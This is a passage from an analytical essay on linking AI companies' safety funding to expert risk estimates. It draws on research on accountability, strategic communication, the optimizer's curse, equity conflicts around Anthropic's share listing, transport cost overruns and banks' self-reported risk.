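A funding link also makes experts answerable to the people who act on their estimates. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when accountability reduces bias, when it has no effect and when it makes bias worse. Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. The kind that helps is what he calls "predecisional accountability to an unknown audience". People have to expect, before they make up their minds, that they will answer to an audience they respect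 and whose views they don't know, and they have to be free of pressure to justify what they said or did before.

These conditions matter because they remove the easy ways to satisfy an audience. Someone who knows what their boss thinks can simply agree, and someone who has already taken a position can concentrate on defending it. Without either option, people tend to look for flaws in their own reasoning before somebody else finds them.

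Many companies would fail to meet these conditions by default. Experts often know whether their managers want to spend money on safety, and an expert who gave a figure last year may feel obliged to stand by it. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated advertising meeting in which accountability sometimes led real agency staff to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. A company could reduce the problem by collecting estimates before managers state a preference and by letting experts revise old figures without having to explain them away.

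Tetlock and Mellers give examples of both good and bad effects of accountability. In some studies, it made people's confidence match their accuracy more closely and led them to take contrary evidence more seriously. In others, it made them stick with failing projects or pay more attention to uninformative details.

*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports the largest test with real forecasts, a ten-month tournament. The researchers randomly assigned 1,850 people to three groups and gave them up to 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. One group was accountable for the accuracy of its forecasts, another for the quality of its reasoning and effort, and the third for both. The researchers averaged each group's forecasts and scored them from 0 (perfect)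 to 2. Always answering 50% to yes-or-no questions scores 0.5.

The group held accountable for accuracy scored 0.28, the group held accountable for reasoning scored 0.33, and the group held accountable for both scored 0.30. In a separate comparison, people with no accountability scored 0.41, while those accountable for accuracy again scored 0.28. The gap of 0.13 is large, but Chang and colleagues say the people in this comparison were not well matched. Those without accountability also received no feedback, which may have hurt their scores as much as the lack of pressure did.

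Holding forecasters accountable for their reasoning had a different advantage. It produced explanations that were more useful to other forecasters, which could help a panel whose members discuss their estimates before revising them.

A funding link alone differs from anything Chang and colleagues tested. It makes an estimate matter, but it doesn't require anyone to check whether the estimate was right or well reasoned. The tournament is therefore better evidence for a link with some kind of review than for a link alone.

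### What carries over to rare harms

The forecasters who were held accountable for accuracy received new scores about three times a month. An expert who estimates the chance of a catastrophe may never learn how accurate the estimate was. If the company funds a mitigation plan and the harm doesn't happen, the plan may have worked or the danger may have been small all along. Tetlock and Mellers point out that intelligence analysts have the same difficulty, because a sound warning can look wrong after policymakers have acted on it.

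The problem also affects experts who have no stake in the plan. Under a US terrorism insurance programme, insurers estimate their losses from imaginary attacks, including a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from an Atlanta street corner. Carpenter and colleagues use this exercise as a model for AI catastrophes, but acknowledge that such estimates never get a "reality check". In their mathematics, they assume the resulting errors are random and average out to zero, so the estimates are more scattered but not pushed up or down overall. That assumption would be hard to defend for a group of colleagues who share the same information and want the same plan funded.

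Experts may also reach a point where more effort doesn't make their estimates more accurate. Tetlock and Mellers imagine three equally skilled analysts judging which countries are secretly spreading nuclear weapons. Some innocent countries look guilty and vice versa, so all three will make mistakes however hard they work. Pressure can change which mistakes they make, for instance if an analyst accepts more false alarms to miss fewer real threats, but it won't make them better at telling the countries apart.

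This limits a funding link more for some questions than for others. An expert estimating how often ransomware attacks succeed, or how much they cost, can consult past cases and crime statistics, and spending extra days on them could well improve the estimate. An expert estimating the chance that a future model will deliberately cause a catastrophe has far less to consult. They might work just as hard and still not produce an estimate accurate enough to improve the funding decision.

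## How can the link reward distorted estimates?

Tying funding to experts' estimates gives them a reason to take care over the estimates, but also a reason to distort them. In the $500 million example, the $3 million plan pays for itself only if it lowers the yearly chance of harm by more than 0.6 percentage points. An expert who wants the plan funded, but believes it would lower the chance by only 0.5 points, has to exaggerate the reduction by just over 0.1 points to justify it. The company then spends $3 million to avoid $2.5 million in expected losses.

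Other people probably wouldn't detect such a small exaggeration, since experts who are trying to be accurate can easily differ by more. The expert may not notice it either. Someone who thinks anything from 0.3 to 0.9 is plausible can settle on 0.7 without feeling dishonest, and wanting the plan to go ahead may be enough to make 0.7 seem the most sensible answer.

Experts are most tempted to distort their estimates for plans just short of the cut-off. If a company saves effort by asking for careful estimates only near the cut-off, it also tells its experts which plans need only a small distortion to pass.

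### Ways to make a plan look better

An expert can raise a plan's mitigation value by changing any of the numbers in the formula. Suppose the expert really believes that the chance of harm is 2% without the plan and 1.5% with it. Each of the lower rows changes one number by enough to win the funding.

| | Chance without plan | Chance with plan | Loss | Cost | Mitigation value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
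| Honest estimate | 2% | 1.5% | $500 million | $3 million | −$0.5 million |
| Higher baseline risk | 2.2% | 1.5% | $500 million | $3 million | $0.5 million |
| Lower residual risk | 2% | 1.3% | $500 million | $3 million | $0.5 million |
| Larger loss | 2% | 1.5% | $700 million | $3 million | $0.5 million |
| Lower cost | 2% | 1.5% | $500 million | $2 million | $0.5 million |

Experts probably take the greatest risk when they misstate a safeguard's cost, because the company will find out what it spent. Testing may also show whether the safeguard works as well as they estimated. Exaggerating the baseline risk of a rare harm is much safer, since even years without the harm may not prove the estimate wrong.

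A higher baseline risk especially helps an expert who describes a plan's effect as a proportion. If the plan cuts the risk by a quarter, it removes 0.5 percentage points from a baseline of 2% and 0.7 from a baseline of 2.8%. The expert can therefore win the funding by exaggerating the baseline risk, even while being honest about the plan's proportional effect.

Splitting a risk into factors, as SaferAI's method does, lets managers see where a total comes from, but it also gives an expert more numbers to adjust. In a model that multiplies four factors, raising each by 10% raises the expected loss by 46%, though none of the four answers looks odd. If the plan still removes the same share of the loss, the avoided loss rises from $2.5 million to almost $3.7 million.

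If managers haven't said whose losses count, the size of the loss is the estimate that experts can distort the most. An expert could multiply the avoided loss by about a hundred by including the $50 billion of damage to other people.

A panel offers some protection, because one expert can't move its average far without giving an answer that stands out. But the panel is no harder to sway than a single expert if all its members believe the plan would cut the chance by only 0.5 percentage points and still want the company to fund it. Each then has to overstate the cut by just over 0.1 points.

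### Harms that bring no money

Experts can also mislead managers through the harms they choose to study. Because a harm without a remedy brings in no mitigation funding, a company's records may fill up over time with harms its teams know how to mitigate. Managers may then mistake these for the largest risks the company faces.

Teams may also describe a harm in the way that suits their remedy. Cybercrime could reasonably be described as a problem of dangerous answers from a model or of criminals stealing the model. A team that builds filters for the model's answers would rather use the first description, because only that one leads to more money for filters.

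A team may also gain by leaving a problem unsolved. Suppose a team receives $3 million a year to watch for a kind of misuse, and a one-off change costing $5 million would end the misuse for good. The company would recover the cost of the change within two years, but the team would lose its budget. The team is also the most likely to know that the change is possible. It could keep improving its monitoring and never look for a permanent fix, without having to hide anything.

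This year's residual risk is next year's baseline risk, so a team that applies for money every year gains from estimating it low in this year's application and high in next year's. Managers could compare the two estimates, but a jump between them wouldn't prove exaggeration, because the risk may really have risen as the company's models improved.

### When managers expect exaggeration

Managers who suspect that an expert adds 0.1 to every answer might subtract 0.1. But if the expert expects that, the expert will add 0.2. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled this kind of guessing. An expert knows something that a decision-maker doesn't and sends a message about it. The decision-maker then chooses an action that affects them both. In *equilibrium*, where neither side can do better by changing its own behaviour, the expert reveals only a range in which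 the truth lies.

For example, suppose managers can give a safety team anything from $0 to $10 million. The right amount depends on how serious a problem is, which only the expert knows. To the managers, every amount in the range seems equally likely to be right. The managers want to give exactly the right amount, but the expert always wants $1 million more, which is a bias of 0.1 if the full range is scaled to 1. For each of them, the harm grows with the square of the difference between the amount given and the amount they want.

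If the managers believed exact figures, an expert who knew that the right amount was $5 million would ask for $6 million. The managers therefore can't trust exact figures, but they can believe an expert who says only whether the right amount is below or above $3 million. They give $1.5 million, the middle of the lower range, if the expert says "below" and $6.5 million if the expert says "above".

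The dividing line has to be at $3 million because an expert who knows that $3 million is right would like to receive $4 million. That is equally far from $1.5 million and $6.5 million, so the expert doesn't mind which the managers choose. If the right amount is lower, the expert prefers $1.5 million, and if it is higher, the expert prefers $6.5 million, so the expert has no reason to lie. A line at $5 million would not work because the managers would then give either $2.5 million or $7.5 million. An expert who knew that $4.5 million was right would want $5.5 million, and so would claim that the right amount was above the line.

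With a bias of b, the line between two messages falls at ½ − 2b, which is 0.3 when b is 0.1. The largest number of messages that the managers can believe is the largest whole number N for which

2 × N × (N − 1) × b < 1

| Extra money the expert wants | Bias (b) | Messages the managers can believe |
|---|---|---|
| $0.1 million | 0.01 | 7 |
| $0.5 million | 0.05 | 3 |
| $1 million | 0.1 | 2 |
| $2.5 million or more | 0.25 or more | 1 |

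When only one message is left, it conveys nothing. The managers ignore the expert and give $5 million every time.

The expert doesn't get more money on average by being biased. With a bias of 0.1, the managers give $1.5 million 30% of the time and $6.5 million 70% of the time. This averages $5 million, which is also the average of the right amounts. The bias only makes the money follow the risk less closely, which hurts the expert too. Crawford and Sobel show that, under further assumptions, both sides would choose the equilibrium with the most messages if they had to choose before the expert learned the facts. An expert who cares about the harm therefore has some reason to welcome a rule that makes their estimates easier to trust.

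In the model, the managers know exactly how biased the expert is. Real managers have to guess, and they could wrongly mark down an engineer's honest estimate of a serious danger because engineers usually ask for too much.

A decision about a single plan is simpler, because managers need only a yes or a no. Suppose they think the $3 million plan is equally likely to cut the yearly chance of harm by any amount from 0 to 1 percentage point, and it is worth funding only if the cut is at least 0.6 points. An expert with a mild bias might recommend the plan whenever the cut is above 0.5. The average cut when this expert recommends it is 0.75, so managers do well to follow the advice, though they waste some money when the cut is between 0.5 and 0.6. An expert with a strong bias might recommend the plan whenever the cut is above 0.1. The average then falls to 0.55, which makes the advice useless,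 and managers should refuse the plan even though it would sometimes be worth funding.

### When everyone exaggerates by the same factor

Exaggeration doesn't change a ranking if it affects every plan equally. Kantor, a consultant who has worked on estimating the risk of terrorist attacks, writes in *Soft Triangles for Expert Aggregation* (2019) that a planner dividing scarce resources among defences needs estimates that are "either accurate, or all inflated by the same factor".

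A company that funds every plan with a positive mitigation value has no such protection. If its experts double their estimates, it will fund plans that avoid harm worth little more than half their cost. Inflated estimates could also persuade managers to set too large a budget.

The ranking can be wrong when teams exaggerate by different factors. Suppose plan A costs $3 million and avoids $6 million in expected losses, or $2 per dollar spent. Plan B costs $2 million and avoids $5 million, or $2.50 per dollar, so it should rank first. If A's team doubles its estimate and B's team adds only 20%, A appears to avoid $4 per dollar and B only $3, so A ranks first instead. Such differences seem likely because the teams that exaggerate most gain the most in the ranking. Teams competing for a fixed budget can't tell in advance how high they need to score, and an honest team loses its place to teams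 that exaggerate.

Adding the same amount to every estimate also changes the order, because it raises the avoided loss per dollar most for the cheapest plans. Suppose plan C costs $1 million and avoids $1.5 million in losses, which puts it last at $1.50 per dollar. If every team adds $4 million to its estimate of avoided loss, C rises to $5.50 per dollar, ahead of B at $4.50 and A at about $3.30.

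To compare defences against a single risk, Kantor suggests asking experts directly how much each defence reduces it. The experts then don't estimate the size of the risk, so they can't exaggerate it, though they can still exaggerate the reduction. Kantor acknowledges that planners usually have to consider several risks and need a common scale to add them up. If the people estimating data leaks exaggerate more than the people estimating ransomware, a plan against leaks will look better than it should.

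### Overestimates from honest experts

A company can end up with inflated estimates even when none of its experts has exaggerated. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the option with the highest estimated value tends to fall short of that estimate, because a high estimate is more likely than a low one to be too high.

Suppose three mitigation plans are all worthless. Experts estimate each plan's value with random errors that average zero and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (a measure of typical error size) of $1 million. If the company picks the plan with the highest estimate, that plan will look worth $850,000 on average. The overestimate grows with the number of plans. With 30 worthless plans, the winner would look worth about $2 million on average, according to figures in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a LessWrong post by the user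 lukeprog.

The problem shrinks when the plans really differ, because the best one is then more likely to win on merit. It shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Smith and Winkler's correction to the paper (2007) gives new figures for three options whose true values are an equal distance apart. In dollars, with the same $1 million errors, they are as follows:

| Gap between true values | Chance of picking the best plan | Average overestimate of the winner |
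|---|---|---|
| $0 | 33% | $850,000 |
| $1 million | 73% | $540,000 |
| $2 million | 92% | $210,000 |
| $3 million | 98% | $70,000 |

The plans managers choose may therefore keep doing worse than promised even if nobody cheated, and honest experts won't necessarily provide a reliable total.

The remedy that Smith and Winkler propose is to pull each estimate towards what such plans are usually worth, and to pull harder when the estimate is less certain. If the true values and the errors both follow bell curves, the adjusted value is

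m + w × (V − m), where w = t² ÷ (t² + e²)

Here V is the experts' estimate, m is the average true value of similar plans, t is how widely their true values vary, and e is the typical error.

This adjustment can change which plan ranks higher. Suppose similar plans are worth nothing on average, after costs, and their true values typically differ from that average by $1 million. Experts value a plan against ransomware at $2 million, with a typical error of $0.5 million, and a plan against a catastrophe at $3 million, with a typical error of $2 million. The adjustment keeps 80% of the ransomware figure and 20% of the catastrophe figure. The ransomware plan then ranks higher, at $1.6 million against $0.6 million.

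Commenters under lukeprog's post asked where m and t would come from. For AI catastrophes, no company has a long list of past plans with known results. The adjustment could also encourage a different distortion, because experts who know about it can protect a favourite plan by overstating their certainty. If the catastrophe experts reported a typical error of $0.5 million, their plan would keep 80% of its value and win with $2.4 million.

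### Reasons to report a low figure

Some of the people who supply estimates would rather the company didn't fund the plan. A product team gains from an estimate below the cut-off if the $3 million would come out of its budget, or if its engineers would have to rebuild a feature to make room for a safeguard. Developers in *The Perils of Agency* complained about burdens of this kind.

Safety research also competes with model development for limited computing power, money and skilled researchers, according to Anthropic's draft prospectus for investors, which The Indian Express reported on in *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Anthropic has said that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety during a sample week in July 2026. A researcher who wants more computing power for the next model has a reason to doubt that a safety plan is worth the resources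 it needs.

The pressure can be much stronger when an estimate might delay a release. In September 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, held back a new model after it did badly in safety evaluations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic says in its draft prospectus that new models drive usage and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If a new model would raise revenue by 5%, an invented figure, a month's delay would cost $280 million, more than 90 times the cost of the $3 million plan.

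An expert who estimates the baseline risk for a funding decision may know that managers will also consider the number when they discuss the release. A high estimate could bring in $3 million for safety but cost the company far more in sales. Some experts may therefore raise their estimates to get the mitigation plan funded while others lower theirs to protect the release, and these distortions would cancel out only by luck.

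Sometimes both groups gain from the same distortion. If the company will release a model only once a safeguard is in place, the product team and the team seeking money to build the safeguard both benefit from a low estimate of the risk that would remain with it in place. Nobody directly involved gains by pointing out that the safeguard may fail, even though overestimating its effectiveness could lead the company to release a dangerous model.

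### Written warnings and lawsuits

A written risk estimate can create legal problems for a company. If the harm it describes happens, the victims may sue, and in a US court they can usually demand relevant internal documents. An estimate that put the chance of harm at 2% a year would help them argue that the company knew about the danger.

A funding link could make the documents more damaging, because it puts the risk, the cost of reducing it and the company's decision in one record. Suppose the company's experts estimate that a $3 million plan would avoid $2.5 million in expected losses, and the company refuses the plan. The refusal follows from the formula, but a jury might conclude that the company knew how to make people safer and decided it cost too much. The record would look worse if the formula had left out $50 billion of damage to other people.

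Managers who worry about this may ask for vaguer wording, prefer to discuss risks in person or avoid commissioning an estimate at all. A company might also send its risk assessments through its lawyers to try to keep them confidential, which would make the numbers harder for anyone else to check.

Silence can also hurt a company legally. A company that never looked for an obvious danger may appear careless, while one that found a danger and paid to reduce it can use the record in its defence. A company therefore has the strongest incentive to keep an estimate low when it doesn't expect to act on it. A written warning can also protect the individual expert, since nobody can later accuse them of having kept quiet. This gives a cautious expert a reason to give a high estimate even when the company would prefer a low one.

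Companies are more willing to warn about risks in general terms. Anthropic's draft prospectus devotes about 80 of its 261 main pages to risks and says that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Companies normally have to tell investors about serious risks before selling them shares, and a broad warning makes it harder for those investors to claim later that they weren't told. An internal risk estimate for a particular model, listed with the price of the safeguard, protects the company less and is easier for opponents to use against it.

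### Staff who own shares

Many AI company employees receive a large part of their pay in shares or stock options. The LessWrong post *pay risk evaluators in cash not equity* argues that this creates an extreme conflict of interest for the people who judge whether a model is safe. The shares would probably lose value if the company stopped building and releasing new models, so anyone who warns of danger may lose a lot of money. The post proposes paying evaluators in cash.

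At the end of June 2026, Anthropic's outstanding options were worth $98.2 billion more than it would cost to exercise them, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Divided equally among the 5,300 people who worked there in September, that would be about $18.5 million each. Actual holdings are surely very unequal, but the filing doesn't give individual amounts.

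Someone with $18.5 million in shares would lose about $185,000 if a warning delayed a release and cut the share price by 1%. An ordinary $3 million mitigation plan at a company worth $1.5 trillion would cost two millionths of the company's value, or $37 on that holding. Owning shares therefore gives experts little reason to resist most funding requests, but it matters much more when an estimate could stop a release or frighten investors.

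The strongest objection to cash pay, according to the post's author, is that a warning is more convincing when the person giving it loses money by doing so, which makes warnings from evaluators with shares more convincing than warnings from those paid in cash. The author replies that a company should act on an estimate regardless of how much money the evaluator lost by reporting it. The person who raised the objection agreed, but did not expect companies to work that well, and still thought they should pay evaluators in cash. The objection also depends on evaluators being willing to give up the money, and they won't give a warning if their shares keep them from reaching an alarming conclusion in the first place.

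Cash pay would also cost the company more up front. One commenter estimated that mid-level engineers and researchers at large AI companies earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity, and that paying a thousand of them entirely in cash would take another $600 million a year. Others replied that only a small fraction of staff evaluate risks. For 50 evaluators, the extra cost would be about $30 million a year. That seems unlikely to stop Anthropic now, since thezvi reports that the company had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026.

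Evaluators might object more than the company to being paid in cash instead of shares. Anthropic bought back shares at about $25.91 in April 2026 and sold them to the public at $83 in November. An evaluator who took the cash at the April price would have missed the threefold gain their colleagues received. A company might have to pay much more to recruit good people on those terms.

It would also have to decide who counts as an evaluator. The post's author names company leaders, safety staff and the people who attack models to find their weaknesses, but many other employees contribute information to assessments. A strict rule would also make it harder for people to move in and out of these jobs. In a company that ties estimates to funding, the list could become very long, because any engineer who estimates a probability would have some influence on the result.

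One commenter suggested keeping equity but having it pay out only if AI safely made the world much better. This would reward the right outcome, though someone would have to decide whether it had happened. An evaluator paid only in cash can still lose a job or a promotion, and may not want to disappoint colleagues who have worked for months on a release.

### What Anthropic's listing changes

In October 2026, Anthropic filed publicly to sell shares, and trading began in November. The listing lets staff reduce their conflict of interest by selling some of their shares. Mint reports in *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* that employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the company publishes its first quarterly results. An employee who sold as much as possible both times would still hold 55%.

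After that, most employees must use trading plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. US rules require at least 30 days between setting up a plan and the first sale, and Anthropic requires 60 for many staff. Other large technology companies usually reserve such plans for senior managers. The policy is meant to prevent insider trading and let executives speak more openly with staff, so it could help a company share its internal risk estimates more widely.

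The trading plans do not remove the conflict of interest. As intended, they stop an evaluator who finds a serious danger from quickly selling their shares before reporting it, but the evaluator still owns the shares when the report comes out. If they have a large sale scheduled for next month, they would gain by waiting until after it to raise the alarm. A public share price also lets staff see, within hours of the news, how much money a warning has lost them. The reported terms are the same for people who assess risks as for other employees.

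Each of Anthropic's seven founders has pledged 80% of their shares to charity, although the filing describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable. According to thezvi, employees receive special voting shares almost entirely in proportion to the shares they pledge to charity. Giving shares away reduces a person's private gain from a high share price. But someone who cares about the charity still wants the price to rise, and may find that motive easier to defend than personal gain.

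### Who gains from a high or a low figure

The same person can appear in several rows of this table. For example, an engineer who owns shares might want money for a plan and also be waiting for a release.

| Person or group | Figures they gain from | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Team asking for money for a plan | High baseline risk, low residual risk | The plan appears to avoid more harm |
| Team asking to renew its budget | High baseline risk | The problem still seems to need the team |
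| Team that has to pay for the plan or install it | Low baseline risk, high residual risk | The plan appears not to be worth its cost |
| Product team waiting for a release | Low baseline risk, or low residual risk if the release depends on the safeguard | The model appears safe enough to release |
| Staff who own shares | Low figures where a high one could delay a release or alarm investors | The share price stays up |
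| Managers worried about lawsuits | Low figures or none in writing, unless they intend to act | Opponents have less evidence that the company knew |
| Expert worried about blame for a missed disaster | High baseline and residual risk | Nobody can say the expert failed to give a warning |
| Expert who cares only about preventing harm | Accurate figures | The money goes where it prevents the most harm |

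## What happened where money already depended on estimates?

Other institutions already tie money to estimates from people with a stake in the result, as AI companies would be doing. Governments approve railways based on their promoters' cost forecasts, and regulators let large banks calculate their own risk. Researchers have also recreated the situation in the laboratory, where they know the truth and can measure how far people's estimates depart from it.

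### Cost forecasts for transport projects

Railway promoters want their project's forecast cost to look low, as a safety team does when it requests money for a mitigation plan. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared forecast and actual construction costs for 258 transport projects in 20 countries, worth $90 billion in total. It used the forecast that decision-makers had when they approved each project, and adjusted for inflation.

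| Type of project | Average cost above forecast | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Rail | 45% | 38 points |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34% | 62 points |
| Roads | 20% | 30 points |
| All projects | 28% | 39 points |

The actual cost was higher than the forecast in 86% of cases. Forecasts had not improved over the 70 years that the data covered.

Promoters object that early forecasts are bound to be rough and that projects change after approval. Los Angeles, for example, paid for safer crossings and new fences that were not in the original plan for its Blue Line. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that rough forecasts should be too high about as often as too low. They also say promoters often leave out safety or environmental work that they will obviously have to pay for later.

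"Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects: Error or Lie?" concludes that lying best explains the underestimates. The paper considers honest optimism less plausible because a whole profession would have learned from its mistakes within 70 years. It also cites Martin Wachs's interviews with American transit planners, some of whom admitted that they had "cooked" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. But it acknowledges that its own figures don't show anyone's intentions, and that it has not finally proved that lying is the main cause.

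One weakness in the argument about learning is that a railway can take a decade to build. By then, the person who forecast its cost may have changed jobs and may never hear how wrong the forecast was.

Overruns can also arise without lying or optimism, through the optimizer's curse, because governments are more likely to build the projects that look cheap. Eliasson and Fosgerau made this argument in a 2013 article on whether overruns reflect deception or selection. Suppose a government can choose between three railways that would each cost $100 million, and that honest forecasts have a typical error of $20 million. If it builds the one with the lowest forecast, that forecast will be about $83 million on average and will be too low seven times out of eight. The railway will then cost about 20% more than forecast, which happens to match the average overrun for roads in the study.

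Few governments choose projects quite so simply, and selection alone would produce rail's 45% overrun only if estimates were typically off by about $37 million. Selection also doesn't explain the planners' admissions. Some forecasters clearly lied, but it's impossible to tell from the overruns how many did.

Funding rules may also affect how accurate forecasts are. Flyvbjerg and colleagues point out that American states receive most of their highway money by a fixed formula, so a low forecast of one road's cost wins them no extra money, while cities that want urban railways compete for federal grants. This might explain why forecasts for roads were more accurate, though the authors call the idea speculative. The costs of railways and tunnels may also be harder to estimate. If the authors are right about funding, a company that ranks its teams' plans against one another would get more distorted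 figures than one that gives each team a fixed budget.

### Correcting forecasts with the record of similar projects

A funder can correct low forecasts without knowing why they are low. In *reference class forecasting*, the funder looks up how similar projects turned out and adjusts the new forecast to match. If past railways cost 45% more than forecast on average, a $100 million forecast for a new railway becomes $145 million.

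Britain's Treasury began asking for adjustments of this kind in 2003. Flyvbjerg later described an early use of the method on a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters put the cost at £320 million, including an allowance for surprises. Reviewers used the record of past rail projects to estimate that the city would need to budget about £400 million to have no more than a one-in-five chance of overspending. Edinburgh later merged and cut back its tram plans, so nobody can compare that figure with a final cost.

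The correction gives decision-makers a more realistic price, but it doesn't make projects cheaper. If overruns fall after a government adopts it, that will be partly because the budgets are larger. It also treats all projects alike. Rail overruns have a standard deviation of 38 points, so some railways come in close to their forecasts, and a 45% adjustment could get a good project rejected even though its promoter was honest. A promoter who expects the adjustment can lower the next forecast to offset it.

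An AI company could still use the method on the costs of its mitigation plans, because it will eventually know what they were. The $3 million plan in the running example avoids $4 million in expected losses. If it overran by 28%, it would cost $3.84 million and its mitigation value would fall from $1 million to $160,000. With a 45% overrun, the figure for rail, the plan would lose money.

Governments always found out what their railways cost, but the forecasts stayed low. Flyvbjerg and colleagues note that the penalties for excessive optimism were generally insignificant. Similarly, knowing that a cost will later appear in the company's accounts does little to stop experts from understating it if they face no consequences for doing so.

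### German banks' estimates for the same borrowers

In banking, a high risk estimate costs the estimator money, much as one at an AI company might block a product team's release. Regulators require banks to fund part of their business with shareholders' money, called *capital*, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Banks usually prefer to hold less of it. International rules that took effect in Germany in 2007 let banks base the requirement partly on their own estimates of how likely each borrower was to default within a year. Lower estimates reduced the capital a bank needed.

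Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied this using German central bank records on 1,603 banks. The 45 that adopted the new approach were among the largest. Supervisors approved each bank's models one group of loans at a time, so for several years a bank's estimates for some loans determined its capital, while its estimates for other loans had no effect on it.

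A firm's chance of default doesn't depend on which bank estimates it, so the researchers could compare different banks' estimates for the same firm in the same year. The estimates were 22 to 29% lower when they determined how much capital the bank had to hold.

The estimates were also less accurate. In every year from 2008 to 2012, more of the loans in the new system defaulted than the banks had estimated. For the other loans, the same banks' estimates were about right or slightly too high. The worst errors were in the quarter of loans that the banks rated safest, where they estimated a default rate of 0.06% and the actual rate was 0.53%. For every €100 of unsecured lending in that group, the banks needed €1.90 of capital, but the actual default rate implied €6.10. Across all the loans in the new system, Behn and colleagues put the shortfall at €34.7 billion, or 76% of what the banks were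 required to hold.

The banks charged higher interest rates on the loans for which they reported less risk, which suggests that they knew about the danger and left it out of their reports. Understating risk could also be unintentional, because when several banks compete to lend to a firm, the one with the most optimistic model may win the business and have its estimate recorded. But an optimistic bank should charge a low rate. The researchers could work out interest rates for only a small part of the sample.

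Banks with more freedom over their models had a wider gap between the capital they held and the losses they suffered. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that the rules stopped banks from updating models that supervisors had already approved. If that were the explanation, banks with more freedom should have done better.

The change was hard to see from outside because it was mostly in new lending. Estimates for loans made in the year after the reform fell further short of the actual default rate than estimates for loans made in the year before. The difference was about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. Supervisors might have noticed if banks had cut their estimates for existing borrowers when a group of loans moved to the new system, but banks didn't do that. Supervisors also examined one model at a time and didn't see the interest rates.

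In 2017, regulators agreed on minimum values for banks' risk estimates and a limit on how much banks could reduce their required capital by using their own models. An AI company could similarly set a minimum for estimates of residual risk, so that no team could win funding by claiming that its safeguard almost never fails.

### When banks had most to gain

In the United States, banks that were short of capital tended to make lower estimates of risk. Plosser and Santos (2014) studied 15 large banks from 2010 to 2013 in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, using nearly 15,000 loans that groups of banks had made jointly. They compared each bank's estimate of the borrower's chance of default with the median for the banks sharing the loan. One bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median, and another's averaged 69% above it.

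Banks with less capital tended to give lower estimates. When a bank's main capital ratio was one percentage point lower, its estimates were about 0.07 percentage points lower, which is a tenth of the typical estimate of 0.7%.

The link between low capital and low risk estimates also appeared when the researchers followed the same bank over time, and it was stronger for borrowers not listed on a stock exchange, where banks have more room for judgement. Both findings suggest that the link is not just due to some banks worrying less about risk, which could lead them to hold little capital and make low estimates without meaning to mislead. Estimates from banks short of capital were also less closely related to the interest rates those banks charged, which fits the theory that advice from people with a stake in the outcome is less informative as well as less accurate.

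Plosser and Santos did not check the estimates against defaults, so they can't say which banks were right. Some disagreements also have causes other than incentives. In *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, Firestone and Rezende (2013) found large differences between nine American banks, but only a few were consistently high or low. In *Banking on Disagreement*, Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues trace some of the disagreement to banks' different models and private information.

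The American and German results also differ in that the understatement in Germany was greatest for the safest borrowers, while in the United States the effect of low capital was greatest for the riskiest. Both teams explain their result by the same feature of the rules, which is that a small cut in the estimate saves more capital when the borrower is safe. The German team reasons that banks would therefore cut estimates most for safe borrowers, while the American team reasons that banks would have to make larger cuts for risky borrowers because each cut saves less. The results may be compatible, because the American study measured the differences in percentage points, which are naturally larger for risky borrowers. But because the explanation can account for either pattern, finding one of them does little to support it.

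Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, studied banks' trading in shares, bonds and currencies, where errors show up within days. Each bank reported the daily loss it expected to exceed on only one trading day in 100, so a bank with accurate estimates should exceed its figure about 0.63 times a quarter. Across 497 quarterly reports from 16 banks between 2002 and 2013, the average was 0.54, so the estimates appeared accurate on average.

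The breaches were concentrated in the financial crisis of 2007–2009, when banks exceeded their figures 1.52 times a quarter, compared with 0.09 times before 2007. They were also more common after a bank had lost capital. A bank whose capital fell by one standard deviation had 1.17 more breaches in the next quarter. Begley and colleagues estimate, using some simplifying assumptions, that such a bank understated its trading risk by about 20%.

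The banks hit hardest by the crisis may simply have had bad models, so the researchers used the penalty rule to separate that explanation from bad incentives. A bank whose losses exceed its risk estimate five or more times in a year faces closer scrutiny and a higher capital requirement. A bank with three breaches in the past nine months still has a good chance of avoiding the penalty, so it has a reason to be cautious. A bank with four will probably reach five even if it is honest, so it has less to lose by understating its risk.

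Banks with zero to three recent breaches averaged 0.28 breaches in the next quarter, while those with four to eight averaged 2.38. A bad model would also produce repeated breaches, but it is less clear why models would suddenly get worse between three breaches and four. The gap remained when the researchers compared only banks with two to seven recent breaches. But only 24 of the quarterly reports came from banks with four to eight, so this test provides limited evidence on its own.

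An AI company that punishes experts only after a fixed number of bad estimates could have the same problem. The penalty would do little to deter an expert who already expected it. The banks' estimates were also least reliable when regulators most needed them, and a company may likewise get its worst estimates when money is short or a competitor is about to release a better model.

### How honest people are when lying is free

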